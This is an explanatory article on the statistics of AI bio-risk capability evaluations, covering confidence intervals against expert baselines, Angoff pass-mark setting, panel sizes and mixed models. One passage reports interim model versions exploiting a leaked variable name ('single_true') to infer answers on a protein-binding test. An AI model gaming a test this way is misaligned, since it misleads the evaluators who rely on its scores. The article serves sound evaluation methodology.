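An analyst can allow for both errors with a method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998 for comparing two percentages, and that others have since extended. She combines the distance from the model's score to its upper limit, 9.4 points, with the distance from the line to its lower limit, 7 points, to get √(9.4² + 7²), or 11.7 points. The adjusted score is 8.6 points below the line, so the upper limit for the difference is −8.6 + 11.7, or about 3 points above the line. The same steps with the model's lower limit and the line's upper limit give a lower limit of about 22 points below the line.

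| Astra's score on ProtocolQA | Difference from the line | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 41.36% | −12.6 points | −26 to −1 |
| 45.37% (refusals counted as successes) | −8.6 points | −22 to +3 |

These intervals may be somewhat too wide. If the experts and the model answered the same questions, a hard set would have lowered both scores, and some of the error would cancel out. OpenAI could check this with a multi-reader multi-case analysis, since it should have the answers to each question. If the 54% is a consensus baseline, as OpenAI's older cards called it, the interval for the line doesn't apply.

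### Above, below or inconclusive

A comparison with a line can have three outcomes. The model is above the line if the whole interval for the difference is positive, and below it if the whole interval is negative. If the interval includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

If a report allows only two outcomes, a score that is not significantly above the line may be wrongly reported as below it. *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for finding liver tumours in scans, shows a related problem. It measured how closely two radiologists' outlines of the tumours overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used this as the standard for human performance. The average over 16 cases was 0.742, with a 95% interval of 0.540 to 0.934. The best program scored 0.791, inside the interval, and *TriALS* calls this "consistent with human-level performance". That is correct, but the interval is so wide that a much worse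 program, scoring 0.55, would also have fit the description.

A rule that requires safeguards only when a model scores significantly above the expert line rewards careless testing. A developer that recruits fewer experts and asks fewer questions gets a wider confidence interval, so it has to add safeguards less often.

Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority margins. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and the new treatment passes only if the interval rules out a shortfall larger than that. A small, noisy trial then fails instead of passing by default. A developer could apply the same rule to safety claims. With a margin of five points, it could call a model safely below the ProtocolQA line only if the upper limit of the difference was under −5. Astra wouldn't qualify with either score. Nor could anyone call it non-inferior to the 80th-percentile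 expert within five points, because the lower limits, −26 and −22, are below −5.

Developers need to justify the margin they choose. A margin of 25 points, for example, would be too wide, because it would let a developer declare Astra's adjusted score as good as the 80th-percentile expert's. But narrow margins require a lot of data. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) planned a study to show that a computer model of a human observer performs about as well as people do. A pilot had found a difference of 5.3 percentage points. With four readers, each looking at different images, the study would need at least 640 cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that does this kind of planning for comparisons of imaging methods.

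Refusals complicate the verdict, but they also suggest a rule. The unadjusted score is a lower bound on ability, and the refusal-adjusted score is an upper bound. A cautious analyst would call a model above the line only if the lower bound is clearly above it, and below the line only if the upper bound is clearly below it. These are the Wilson intervals for Astra's four tests in the High category:

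| Test | Line | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.3% to 61.1% | 57.7% to 68.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 32.5% to 50.8% | 36.3% to 54.8% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 50.7% to 74.4% | 79.9% to 95.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 40.7% to 56.2% | 55.7% to 70.6% |

The virology result is above the line by any method. ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge are inconclusive. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra seems to be above the line in both columns, but the line comes from only twelve people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the unadjusted difference would run from about 0 to 22 points, and a larger standard deviation would extend it below zero. If refusals count as successes, the lead is 27 points and the interval stays well above zero. So one of Astra's three crossings is secure without any assumption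 about refusals, and a second is secure if Astra could have answered most of the questions it refused.

### Three tests out of four

Astra's three crossings out of four look like stronger evidence than a single crossing, but it's not obvious how much stronger.

Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the line on all four tests, and the tests are independent. Each measured score has a 50% chance of being above the line. If the developer requires a clear crossing, meaning that the whole 95% interval is above the line, the chance is 2.5% per test. The last column is for a more capable model, which has an 80% chance of a clear crossing on each test.

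| Rule for an overall crossing | Model at the line, scores only | Model at the line, clear crossings only | More capable model, clear crossings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four | 94% | 10% | 99.8% |
| At least three of four | 31% | 0.006% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | almost 0 | 41% |

If we count every score above the line, with no allowance for noise, a model that hasn't really passed any line will still score above at least three of the four almost a third of the time. If we count only clear crossings, false alarms almost disappear, but requiring all four would miss the more capable model more often than not. If missing a dangerous model is the worse error, one clear crossing is a sensible trigger. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can demand more confidence on each test. With a 1.25% chance of a false alarm on each of four tests, the chance of at least one is no more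 than 5%.

The tests probably aren't independent, which would change these figures. All four involve troubleshooting, and OpenAI may have recruited the experts through the same channels. If all four tests always agreed, three crossings would be no more informative than one.

Refusals are another shared source of error. OpenAI said that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed most of the large jumps in reported scores to safety training rather than ability. When refusals count as successes, a model that becomes more cautious will cross more lines even if its ability has not improved.

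A count also leaves out how far the model scored above each line. Astra was about 25 points above the virology line before the adjustment, and that counts as one test, just as a lead of half a point would. A reader would learn more from the size of each difference, with its interval, than from the count.

### Acting on an inconclusive result

The case for precaution starts with how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is k times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Then safeguards are worth adding whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + k). If k is 20, the cut-off is about 5%.

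For ProtocolQA, the adjusted score is 8.6 points below the line, and the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. If every true difference was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that Astra is really above the line is about 8%. On this test alone, a developer with k = 20 would add safeguards and one with k = 5 wouldn't. (Being above a line on a written test isn't the same as being dangerous, so the real calculation would need another step.)

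The measured score may also be too low. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer attempts could improve its performance. A developer that has to act on inconclusive results also has good reason to recruit more experts and write more questions.

However, small tests give inconclusive results over a wide range of scores. With 108 questions and 19 experts, a model would have to score below about 42% on ProtocolQA to be clearly below the 54% line, and above about 68% to be clearly above it. If every inconclusive result counts as a crossing, the developer has in effect moved its line from 54% to 42%. The size of that shift depends on how many experts and questions the developer could afford, which has nothing to do with danger. If 42% is the right score at which to act, it would be more honest to set the line there.

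False alarms also do harm. Safeguards turn away biologists with legitimate questions, and if developers put every model in the High category as a precaution, the category stops distinguishing between models. A developer can also use precaution to avoid ever reaching a finding, by calling its models High "precautionarily" for years without doing the laboratory studies that might show whether they belong in that category.

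These objections seem weaker than the case for precaution when the safeguards already exist. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High in biology, so doing the same for Astra was a relatively small burden. The objections are stronger when a model might be the first to reach a threshold, particularly a Critical one, where the required safeguards can disrupt the developer's own research. In that case, a reasonable compromise is to apply the safeguards immediately for a limited period while collecting enough data for a verdict.

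## What if experts set the line by judgement instead of taking the test?

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had not reached the Critical threshold in biology because the model stayed below the line on all four tests in that category. But OpenAI reports no human scores for those tests. It set the lines by asking people what score would be worrying, so the uncertainty in the lines comes from differences in opinion rather than skill.

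### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI set the line for three of the tests by combining its own discussions with a survey of 14 external experts. In the SHP2 test, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations in SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and predicts the rest. In the coronavirus test, it predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through 35 mammals' versions of ACE2, a surface protein. In the phage test, a virus that infects bacteria evolves for 30 days alongside a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and the model predicts which mutations will appear next.

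The lines for two tests that OpenAI has retired were based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists. Where OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse, the table gives the better of the two scores.

| Test | Measure | Line | Astra | Experts surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 protein function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 14 |
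| Phage–plasmid evolution | negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 14 |
| Protein binding (retired) | success rate | 30% | 0% | 20 |
| DNA design (retired) | win rate against Ledidi, a free design program | 90% | 11.27% | 20 |

The fourth current test is about whether modified virus shells will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600, proportionally the closest it came to any of these lines. OpenAI attributes the line to "internal and external expert guidance" and doesn't say how many people gave that guidance.

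It also doesn't say what the 14 or the 20 experts were asked, what they answered, how much they disagreed or how much weight the survey had compared with the internal discussions. We don't know whether the experts had seen any model's score before they answered. OpenAI admits that setting these lines is difficult, calls the approach preliminary and expects to change the lines as it learns more.

Some of the scales make it hard to judge where the line should be. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect predictions give 1. At the line of 0.60, the typical error is still √0.40, or 63%, of the error from always guessing the average. For Astra it is 77%. To judge whether 0.60 is alarming, an expert would want to know the highest score that noise in the laboratory measurements allows, which the card doesn't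 give. If that maximum were 0.70, a model at 0.60 would be nearly as good as possible.

The phage score is worse. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mutations that really appeared. If it is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, 9.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000, and 12.58 to about 1 in 290,000. Few biologists will have any feeling for which of those would help someone to design a dangerous virus. Here, at least, OpenAI also used a baseline calculated from the genes and positions that had mutated repeatedly in other runs of the experiment, so the line depends less on opinion. (The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35, which is closer to the line than Astra.)

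The retired tests show another weakness of judging a test on paper. Each protein-binding task had five candidates, exactly one of which worked. OpenAI didn't tell the models this, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". If naming the right candidate is enough for credit, a model that knows there is only one can score 20% by guessing, so reaching a line of 30% is much less impressive. Experts who judged the test as OpenAI intended it would not have allowed for this guessing.

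### How much could 14 opinions move the line?

Suppose each of the 14 experts named an R² for the SHP2 test and OpenAI set the line at the average. If their answers had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the line would be 0.15 / √14, or about 0.04, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.69. Astra's score of 0.40 is well below that. The interval would reach 0.40 only if the standard deviation were about 0.35, which would be a very large disagreement on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 1.

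So the choice of 14 experts probably doesn't matter much for Astra, but the choice to average their answers might. If experts' answers follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, about 9% of experts would put the line at 0.40 or lower, which is roughly one of the 14. A developer who thinks missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm could reasonably use the tenth percentile of the experts' answers instead of their mean. That would put the line at 0.41, with Astra just 0.01 below it.

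This will matter more as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 on SHP2, so two more gains the size of Astra's would bring a model to the 0.60 line. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI still included all three survey-based tests in its card for GPT-Rosalind-6.

### How examiners set a pass mark

Professional exams have the same problem, because someone has to decide what score makes a nurse or a pilot competent, and no formula can supply the answer. The most popular solution is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Judges estimate the probability that a randomly chosen borderline candidate, one just competent enough to pass, would answer each question correctly, as *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method* explains.

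Questionmark (2013), a company that sells testing software, lists five steps: select the judges, have them take the test, have them rate each question, review the ratings and calculate the pass mark. Here is the calculation for four invented judges and three questions.

| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Judge's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
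| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |

Judge A expects the borderline candidate to get 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 of the three questions right, so Judge A's pass mark is 60%. The exam's pass mark is the mean of the four judges' pass marks, 57.5%.

The judges' pass marks have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 9.6 / √4, or 4.8 points. With only four judges, the 95% interval is wide, from about 42% to 73%.

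Ricker uses "standard error" for the standard deviation of the judges' pass marks, 9.6 points in the example, without dividing by the square root of the number of judges. For 14 judges the two numbers differ by a factor of 3.7, so anyone who reports a "standard error" should say which one it is.

By the same formula, if judges' pass marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the mean with five judges, 6 with 14 and 5 with 20. Going from 14 to 20 judges therefore narrows the interval by only about a point on each side. *The Use of Subsets* suggests that judges may reach an equivalent pass mark by rating only half of the questions, and an organiser could use the time saved to recruit more judges.

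### Talking it over

Judges often make their estimates twice and share information in between. This can correct plain mistakes, such as a misread question. It also makes the judges agree more, so the formula no longer works.

Suppose the four judges discuss their estimates and return with pass marks of 55%, 55%, 60% and 60%. The mean is still 57.5%, but the standard error has fallen from 4.8 points to 1.4. The judges may have learned from each other, or B and D may have given way to A, who is senior and talks a lot. The numbers would be the same in either case, and a group with a different senior judge might have settled on 70%.

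MacCann and Stanley (2004), in *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging*, therefore calculate the standard error from the judges' independent first-round estimates. They note that this method can't account for the effects of collaboration in later rounds. It still seems the right compromise for an AI developer, who would collect private answers first, report how much they vary, and then let the experts talk. If nobody records the first answers, the developer can't later calculate the uncertainty of a line that came out of several rounds of discussion.

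### Errors that all the judges share

A larger panel doesn't correct an error that all the judges share, just as it doesn't correct recruitment bias. For example, specialists who have forgotten how hard they once found their work could easily all overestimate the borderline candidate.

Exam organisers can partly check the judges' estimates once real candidates have taken the test, by comparing them with how candidates near the pass mark did. They can also find inconsistent judges, such as one who gives the borderline candidate a better chance on a hard question than on an easy one.

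Even with this check, it's not clear that a pass mark can be correct in the way a measurement can. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text on educational measurement, quotes Richard Jaeger's opinion that if a right answer exists, it exists only in the judges' minds. It also gives Gregory Cizek's definition of standard setting, which compares it to due process in law. In his view, a pass mark deserves respect because people properly followed a sensible procedure rather than because they found a true boundary between competent and incompetent.

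A developer's line is a little different, since there presumably is some level of ability at which a model starts to help people build weapons. But nobody can observe that level safely, so in practice developers have to justify the line mainly by the procedure used to set it. This makes the missing details of OpenAI's surveys more serious than they would be for an ordinary measurement. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer* lists documenting the process as one of the stages of setting a pass mark.

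### What carries over to a test nobody has taken

The Angoff method needs judges who can picture a borderline candidate. Nursing instructors can do this because they have taught hundreds of students, some of whom barely passed, but nobody has worked with a model that is only just able to help an expert develop a new pathogen.

An expert who names a line for the SHP2 test therefore has to guess both how much predictive ability would be dangerous and what that ability would score on the test. A biosecurity specialist may have a good idea about the first and none about the second, while the reverse may be true of a protein engineer. A survey could ask about the two separately, for instance by asking weapons specialists how many rounds of laboratory work a model would have to save before it changed what an attacker could do, and asking protein engineers what R² would save that many rounds.

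The Angoff method's question-by-question estimates are also hard to apply to SHP2, which gives one score for about 200 predictions per dataset and has no separate questions that a model gets right or wrong. Experts have to judge the total directly instead of making a small, concrete judgement about each question. Reference scores could partly make up for this. For the virus-shell test, OpenAI reports that a simple method based on the protein language model ESM-2 scores 0.288. An expert who sees that number can at least say how much better than existing software a model would have to be.

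The most useful step to borrow may be the one where judges take the test. These tests would be a lot of work for people, but the 57 participants in Dyno's RNA task did something similar in two or three hours with ordinary software. If even three or four of the surveyed experts had tried the SHP2 test, all 14 would have had a better basis for their answers. So few attempts couldn't have set the line, but they would have quickly shown whether 0.60 was trivial or hopeless.

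*Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes two professional standards that also apply here. One requires a process that lets judges use their knowledge and experience reasonably. The other prohibits adjusting the pass mark of a licensing exam to control how many people pass. For a developer, the equivalent would be raising a line because the next model is about to cross it. OpenAI's plan to revise its lines is sensible for tests this new, but it would be more convincing if the company fixed each revision before running the next model.

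### When experts rate the model itself

Experts can also skip the test and judge the model directly. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 by having specialists try to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rate how much it had helped on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier.

Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches a score of 3. Another found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0, the score for a model that offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

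| Summary of 3, 3 and 0 | Value | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | The model saves an expert meaningful time |
| Median | 3 | It is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| Range | 0 to 3 | Experts disagree about whether it helps at all |

The mean of 2 is the worst of these, because no chemist gave that rating. It also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, though nothing in the wording of the scale supports that. Its 95% interval would be 2 ± 4.3, which is wider than the whole scale. The median describes the majority, but it would have fallen to 1.5 if one of the two favourable chemists had not taken part. With only three ratings there is no reason to summarise, and Anthropic sensibly describes all three.

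The disagreement could have several causes. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the chemists may have asked for help with very different things. The third may have known so much that the model had nothing to add, or may have run into refusals, which the helpful-only version still produced occasionally. Anthropic could separate these explanations by having each chemist also rate the other two conversations. If all three gave the third chemist's conversation a 0, the model failed there. If the other two gave it a 3, the third chemist rates more harshly than they do.

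No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score that matters for CB-2. This is more reassuring when more experts have scored the model. If none of n experts gives a 4, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all such experts who would give one is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 63% for three chemists and 28% for a panel of nine.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2. But it objects that the decision depends too heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and asks Anthropic to recruit more. It also criticises the lack of a third-party check on the chemical and biological findings. Both complaints seem fair. The second may be easier to fix, since an outsider with access to the transcripts could rate them without new experiments.

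OpenAI used an even smaller panel for GPT-6.2 Astra. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards, using simple, open-ended prompts. They concluded, in a passage that Turner quotes, that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. By the same formula, even when two experts agree, up to 78% of their peers could have reached a different verdict. A small panel makes sense here, though, because each additional expert is another person who might learn something dangerous.

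### Five teams

The crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1 also relied on ratings, but of people's work rather than of the model. Anthropic had the same graders rate the plans of five teams, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists, after giving each team 16 hours. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

With only two specialist teams among the five, a rank test cannot show at the usual 5% level that specialists do better than generalists, even if they are far better. The test ranks the five plans from first to fifth. If specialists and generalists are equally good, the two specialist teams are equally likely to take any of the ten possible pairs of places. They would take first and second, their best possible result, by chance one time in ten, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/10.

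The specialist teams also did not take both top places on any measure, because the best generalist team always beat one of them. The p-value on each measure is therefore at least 2/10. The result "could not distinguish" was almost guaranteed before anyone wrote a plan. Even if specialists really had an advantage of one standard deviation, which is large, they would take the top two places in only about 36% of such exercises.

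The same arithmetic would apply if the graders instead tried to guess who wrote each plan. A grader who knows that two of the five plans came from specialists has a one in ten chance of picking both correctly by guessing at random. If several graders all picked correctly, that would show that the specialists' plans could be told apart from the other three, but the graders would still be judging only two specialist teams.

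Three teams of each kind would lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/20, and four of each to 1/70. Reaching either value would require every specialist team to beat every generalist team.

Anthropic's interpretation, that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, may still be right, and the details are better evidence for it. The specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed, which explains how they could keep a small advantage. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said that the task would have been impossible without the model. But this was only their estimate, and a comparison group working without the model would be much more informative.

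A small exercise errs on the side of caution here. Finding no difference between specialists and generalists suggests that the model can replace scarce expertise, so missing a real difference makes the model look more dangerous. In the red teaming, by contrast, a small panel is more likely to miss the expert who would have given a 4.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for two scenarios with 16 participants each. In one scenario 13 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 did. The participants worked in teams, so each scenario produced fewer than 16 independent opinions. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But they gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

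Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach CB-2, but asks what number would have changed the decision. The quoted results give no line for any of these ratings. Anthropic could set one before the next exercise, for example a feasibility score of 6 for any plan from a generalist team. The number would be a matter of opinion, like OpenAI's 0.60, but setting it in advance would prevent Anthropic from deciding what counts as alarming after seeing the ratings.

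## How many experts are enough, and what can be done with fewer?

Fourteen experts can be enough to show that a model outscores 80% of an expert population, but showing that it outscores 95% takes at least 59. A developer should therefore decide which claim it wants to be able to support before it starts recruiting.

Both numbers follow from one condition. As explained earlier, the chance that a whole panel of n experts is below the population's 80th percentile is 0.8ⁿ. For the best expert to exceed the percentile with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05. In general, for a percentile q written as a fraction,

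qⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ log 0.05 / log q.

For q = 0.8 the result is 13.4, so the developer needs 14 experts. If the model beats all 14, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it outscores at least 80% of the population. A developer that wants to be able to make this claim even if the model loses to one expert needs a larger panel.

| Share of the population outscored | Panel size if the model beats everyone | Panel size if it beats all but one |
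|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| at least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimum sizes. A model that really outscores 95% of experts has only a 49% chance of beating all 14 members of a panel (0.95¹⁴), so about half the time the developer couldn't make a true claim. The chance rises to 70% with 22 experts and one defeat allowed, and to 81% with 30 experts and two defeats allowed. A panel of about 30 is therefore more realistic for a claim about the 80th percentile. The developer has to fix the panel size and the number of defeats allowed in advance, or it could keep recruiting experts until it got the result it wanted.

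Estimating where a line falls takes more experts than many panels have. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, estimating the mean to within five points either side with 95% confidence takes about 22 experts. Estimating the 80th percentile with the same precision takes about 30 if scores are normally distributed, and about 45 without that assumption.

### Detecting a ten-point lead

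Suppose a model's true lead over the average expert is ten points. The number of experts needed to show that the model is ahead depends on the power the developer wants, meaning the chance that the test detects a real lead. The usual target is 80%.

Assume that experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, that the model's true score is 50%, and that the errors in the two scores are independent. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the lead has to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). The standard error can therefore be at most 10 / 2.8, or about 3.57 points. With n experts and m questions for the model,

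12² / n + 50² / m ≤ 3.57²

| Questions the model answers | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | no panel is large enough |
| 200 | about 600 |
| 300 | 33 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 15 |

An exact calculation with the t distribution raises the number of experts needed by one or two for the smaller panels. With fewer than about 200 questions, the model's score is too uncertain for a panel of any size to reliably detect a ten-point lead. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions and ProtocolQA has 108, so both are too short on these assumptions. The assumptions are a little pessimistic if the experts and the model answer the same questions.

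The variation in experts' scores matters even more than the number of questions. On the three ABC-Bench tasks, the standard errors that Liu and colleagues report imply standard deviations of about 42, 25 and 27 points. Detecting a ten-point lead would take roughly 135, 50 and 57 experts, even if the model's score were known exactly, but the panels had 12, 13 and 9. The panels were still adequate for detecting large leads. Twelve experts can reliably detect a lead of 35 to 40 points on the Fragment Design task, and four of the eight models led by more than 55 points.

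Simulation is easier than a formula when the design is complicated. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) simulated 2,000 studies for each design under consideration, with between 250 and 2,000 test items. To detect the difference between people (80.6% accuracy in an earlier study) and AI (87.7%) with 90% power, 250 items were enough. Distinguishing AI alone from people working with AI (89.3%) required 1,500 items. The simulations also varied how much the items differed in difficulty, and a developer with a small panel could likewise vary how much the experts differ.

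### More experts or more questions?

If n experts all answer the same m questions, the variance of the panel's mean is

σ²(experts) / n + σ²(questions) / m + σ²(residual) / (nm)

The σ² terms are the variance in experts' abilities, the variance in questions' difficulties, and the remaining variance, from things like an expert happening to know one particular protocol. As with radiologists and cases, adding questions can't make up for having too few experts, or vice versa.

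Suppose experts average 30% on a test, with variances of 100, 300 and 1,700 squared percentage points. The first is the variance from real differences between experts, so those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Experts | Questions | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 | 8.33 + 2.00 + 0.94 | 3.4 points |
| 12 | 300 | 8.33 + 1.00 + 0.47 | 3.1 points |
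| 24 | 150 | 4.17 + 2.00 + 0.47 | 2.6 points |
| 12 | unlimited | 8.33 | 2.9 points |

Doubling the number of experts cuts the standard error by almost a quarter, while doubling the number of questions barely reduces it. Adding 12 experts reduces it more than adding any number of questions would. On a very short test, however, doubling the questions helps more. With 12 experts and 10 questions, the standard error is 7.2 points, and doubling the questions reduces it to 5.5, compared with 6.4 for doubling the experts.

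A developer can also recruit more experts and ask each of them fewer questions. In the example, twelve experts give 1,800 answers. If 36 experts each answered 50 of the 150 questions, with each question answered equally often, the total would be the same but the standard error would fall from 3.4 to 2.4 points. OpenAI did something similar on TroubleshootingBench, giving each expert a third of the questions. However, fewer questions per expert make individual scores noisier, which raises a line set at a high percentile.

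*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in 22 benchmarks for AI agents, where the same algebra applies to scaffolds as to experts. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools, and a model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. The paper measured reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that a ranking of models would hold up better under new conditions. With so few scaffolds, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected value from 0.44 to 0.75.

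### What expert time costs

For a test that takes a few hours, cost is rarely a good reason to stop at twelve experts. Liu and colleagues' experts spent 175 hours in total on the ABC-Bench tasks and were paid $200 per finished task. At that rate, fees for 59 experts doing one task each would be $11,800, though finding the experts and checking their qualifications would cost extra. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports hourly pay of $50 for participants who wrote code and $28 for experts who didn't.

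Long tasks are far more expensive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models design AI experiments, with attempts lasting up to 120 hours. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including computing and a salary of $119 an hour, compared with $282 per attempt for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At the human price, 14 experts on a single task would cost about $128,000, and 59 about $540,000.

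Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the line. With 95% probability, the best of three experts falls between the 29th and 99th percentiles of the population they are drawn from, and the best of 14 would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations better. Opus 5.5 matched the line with less than half the computing power the experts needed, and the 95% interval for that advantage excludes equality. A larger panel would probably have reduced the advantage, because the line was set by the best of only about three people.

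### Getting more out of sparse data

A raw percentage throws away information about which questions each expert answered. Two experts may both score 40%, one of them on much harder questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, takes account of this by estimating people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

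where p is the chance of a correct answer. If an expert has a 30% chance on some question, one whose ability is a unit higher has a 54% chance. On a question that is also a unit harder, she is back to 30%.

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) can use the same equation, but it treats the experts and the questions as samples from larger populations, usually assumed to be normally distributed. Eckes, a specialist in language testing, describes how Choi and Wilson used such a model to combine item response theory with the kind of variance analysis in the formula above.

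The US standards agency NIST has proposed using generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for AI evaluation. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. For accuracy on all similar questions, the GLMM gave much the same estimates as ordinary averages, but with narrower intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the extra precision requires more assumptions, some of which an analyst can check.

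For a panel, the input would be one row per answer, recording the expert, the question and whether the answer was right. The output would be estimates, with intervals, of each expert's ability, each question's difficulty and the variances. A developer needs those variances, converted from log-odds to percentage points, to plan its next panel.

A hierarchical model can also share information between panels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian models of this kind for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The analyst has to specify a prior, meaning what she considers plausible before seeing the data. For the twelve TroubleshootingBench experts, the prior could be based on the standard deviations estimated earlier for the virology and ProtocolQA panels, about 11 and 14 points. The model's estimate would move away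 from those values if the spread of the twelve scores was clearly different.

A statistical model can't make up for a design in which groups of experts share too few questions. If virologists answer only virology questions and bacteriologists only bacteriology questions, lower scores among the virologists could mean that they are weaker or that their questions are harder. Hardy and colleagues point out that using a prior will still produce an estimate, but one the data don't support. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test may have this problem, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* says its experts answered subsets of questions tailored to their fields. Including ten common questions in every expert's set would help.

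AI models could answer every question, and their answers could supply the missing difficulty estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such attempts, including one with 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and another with three physicians and four language models on 50 clinical scenarios. In an education study that used six language models to enlarge a small human sample, the models' abilities were too similar, and the results depended on how the researchers added them. The questions that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the questions were for models and the difficulty labels their writers had given them. A few more human answers are therefore as useful as many machine answers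 for setting a human line.

### How much the assumed distribution matters

An earlier example showed that a bell curve can misplace a high percentile. The bell curve in log-odds that a GLMM normally uses has the same weakness. These three invented populations all have a mean ability of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Distribution of ability | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
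| Bell curve in percentage points | 38% | 46% |
| Bell curve in log-odds, as in a GLMM | 38% | 48% |
| 90% generalists near 27%, 10% specialists near 59% | 30% | 59% |

Choosing between the two bell curves makes almost no difference at the 80th percentile. If a tenth of the population are specialists, both curves put the 80th percentile eight points too high and the 95th more than ten points too low. In that case, 28% of panels of twelve (0.9¹²) would include no specialist to reveal the mistake. A sensible precaution is to fit the model with two or three distributions and publish the line from each. If the AI model has crossed some of these lines but not others, the verdict depends on the assumed distribution rather than on the experts.

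### Human groups on a common scale

The most ambitious way to make use of sparse data is to combine human scores from many different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, rates AI models and benchmarks on one scale. A model gets a high rating if it does well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data, treating each group as another model.

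Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, above individual domain experts and below committees. The Lab estimated by extrapolation that models passed the domain-expert level in May 2025 and would reach the level of top performers around October 2027.

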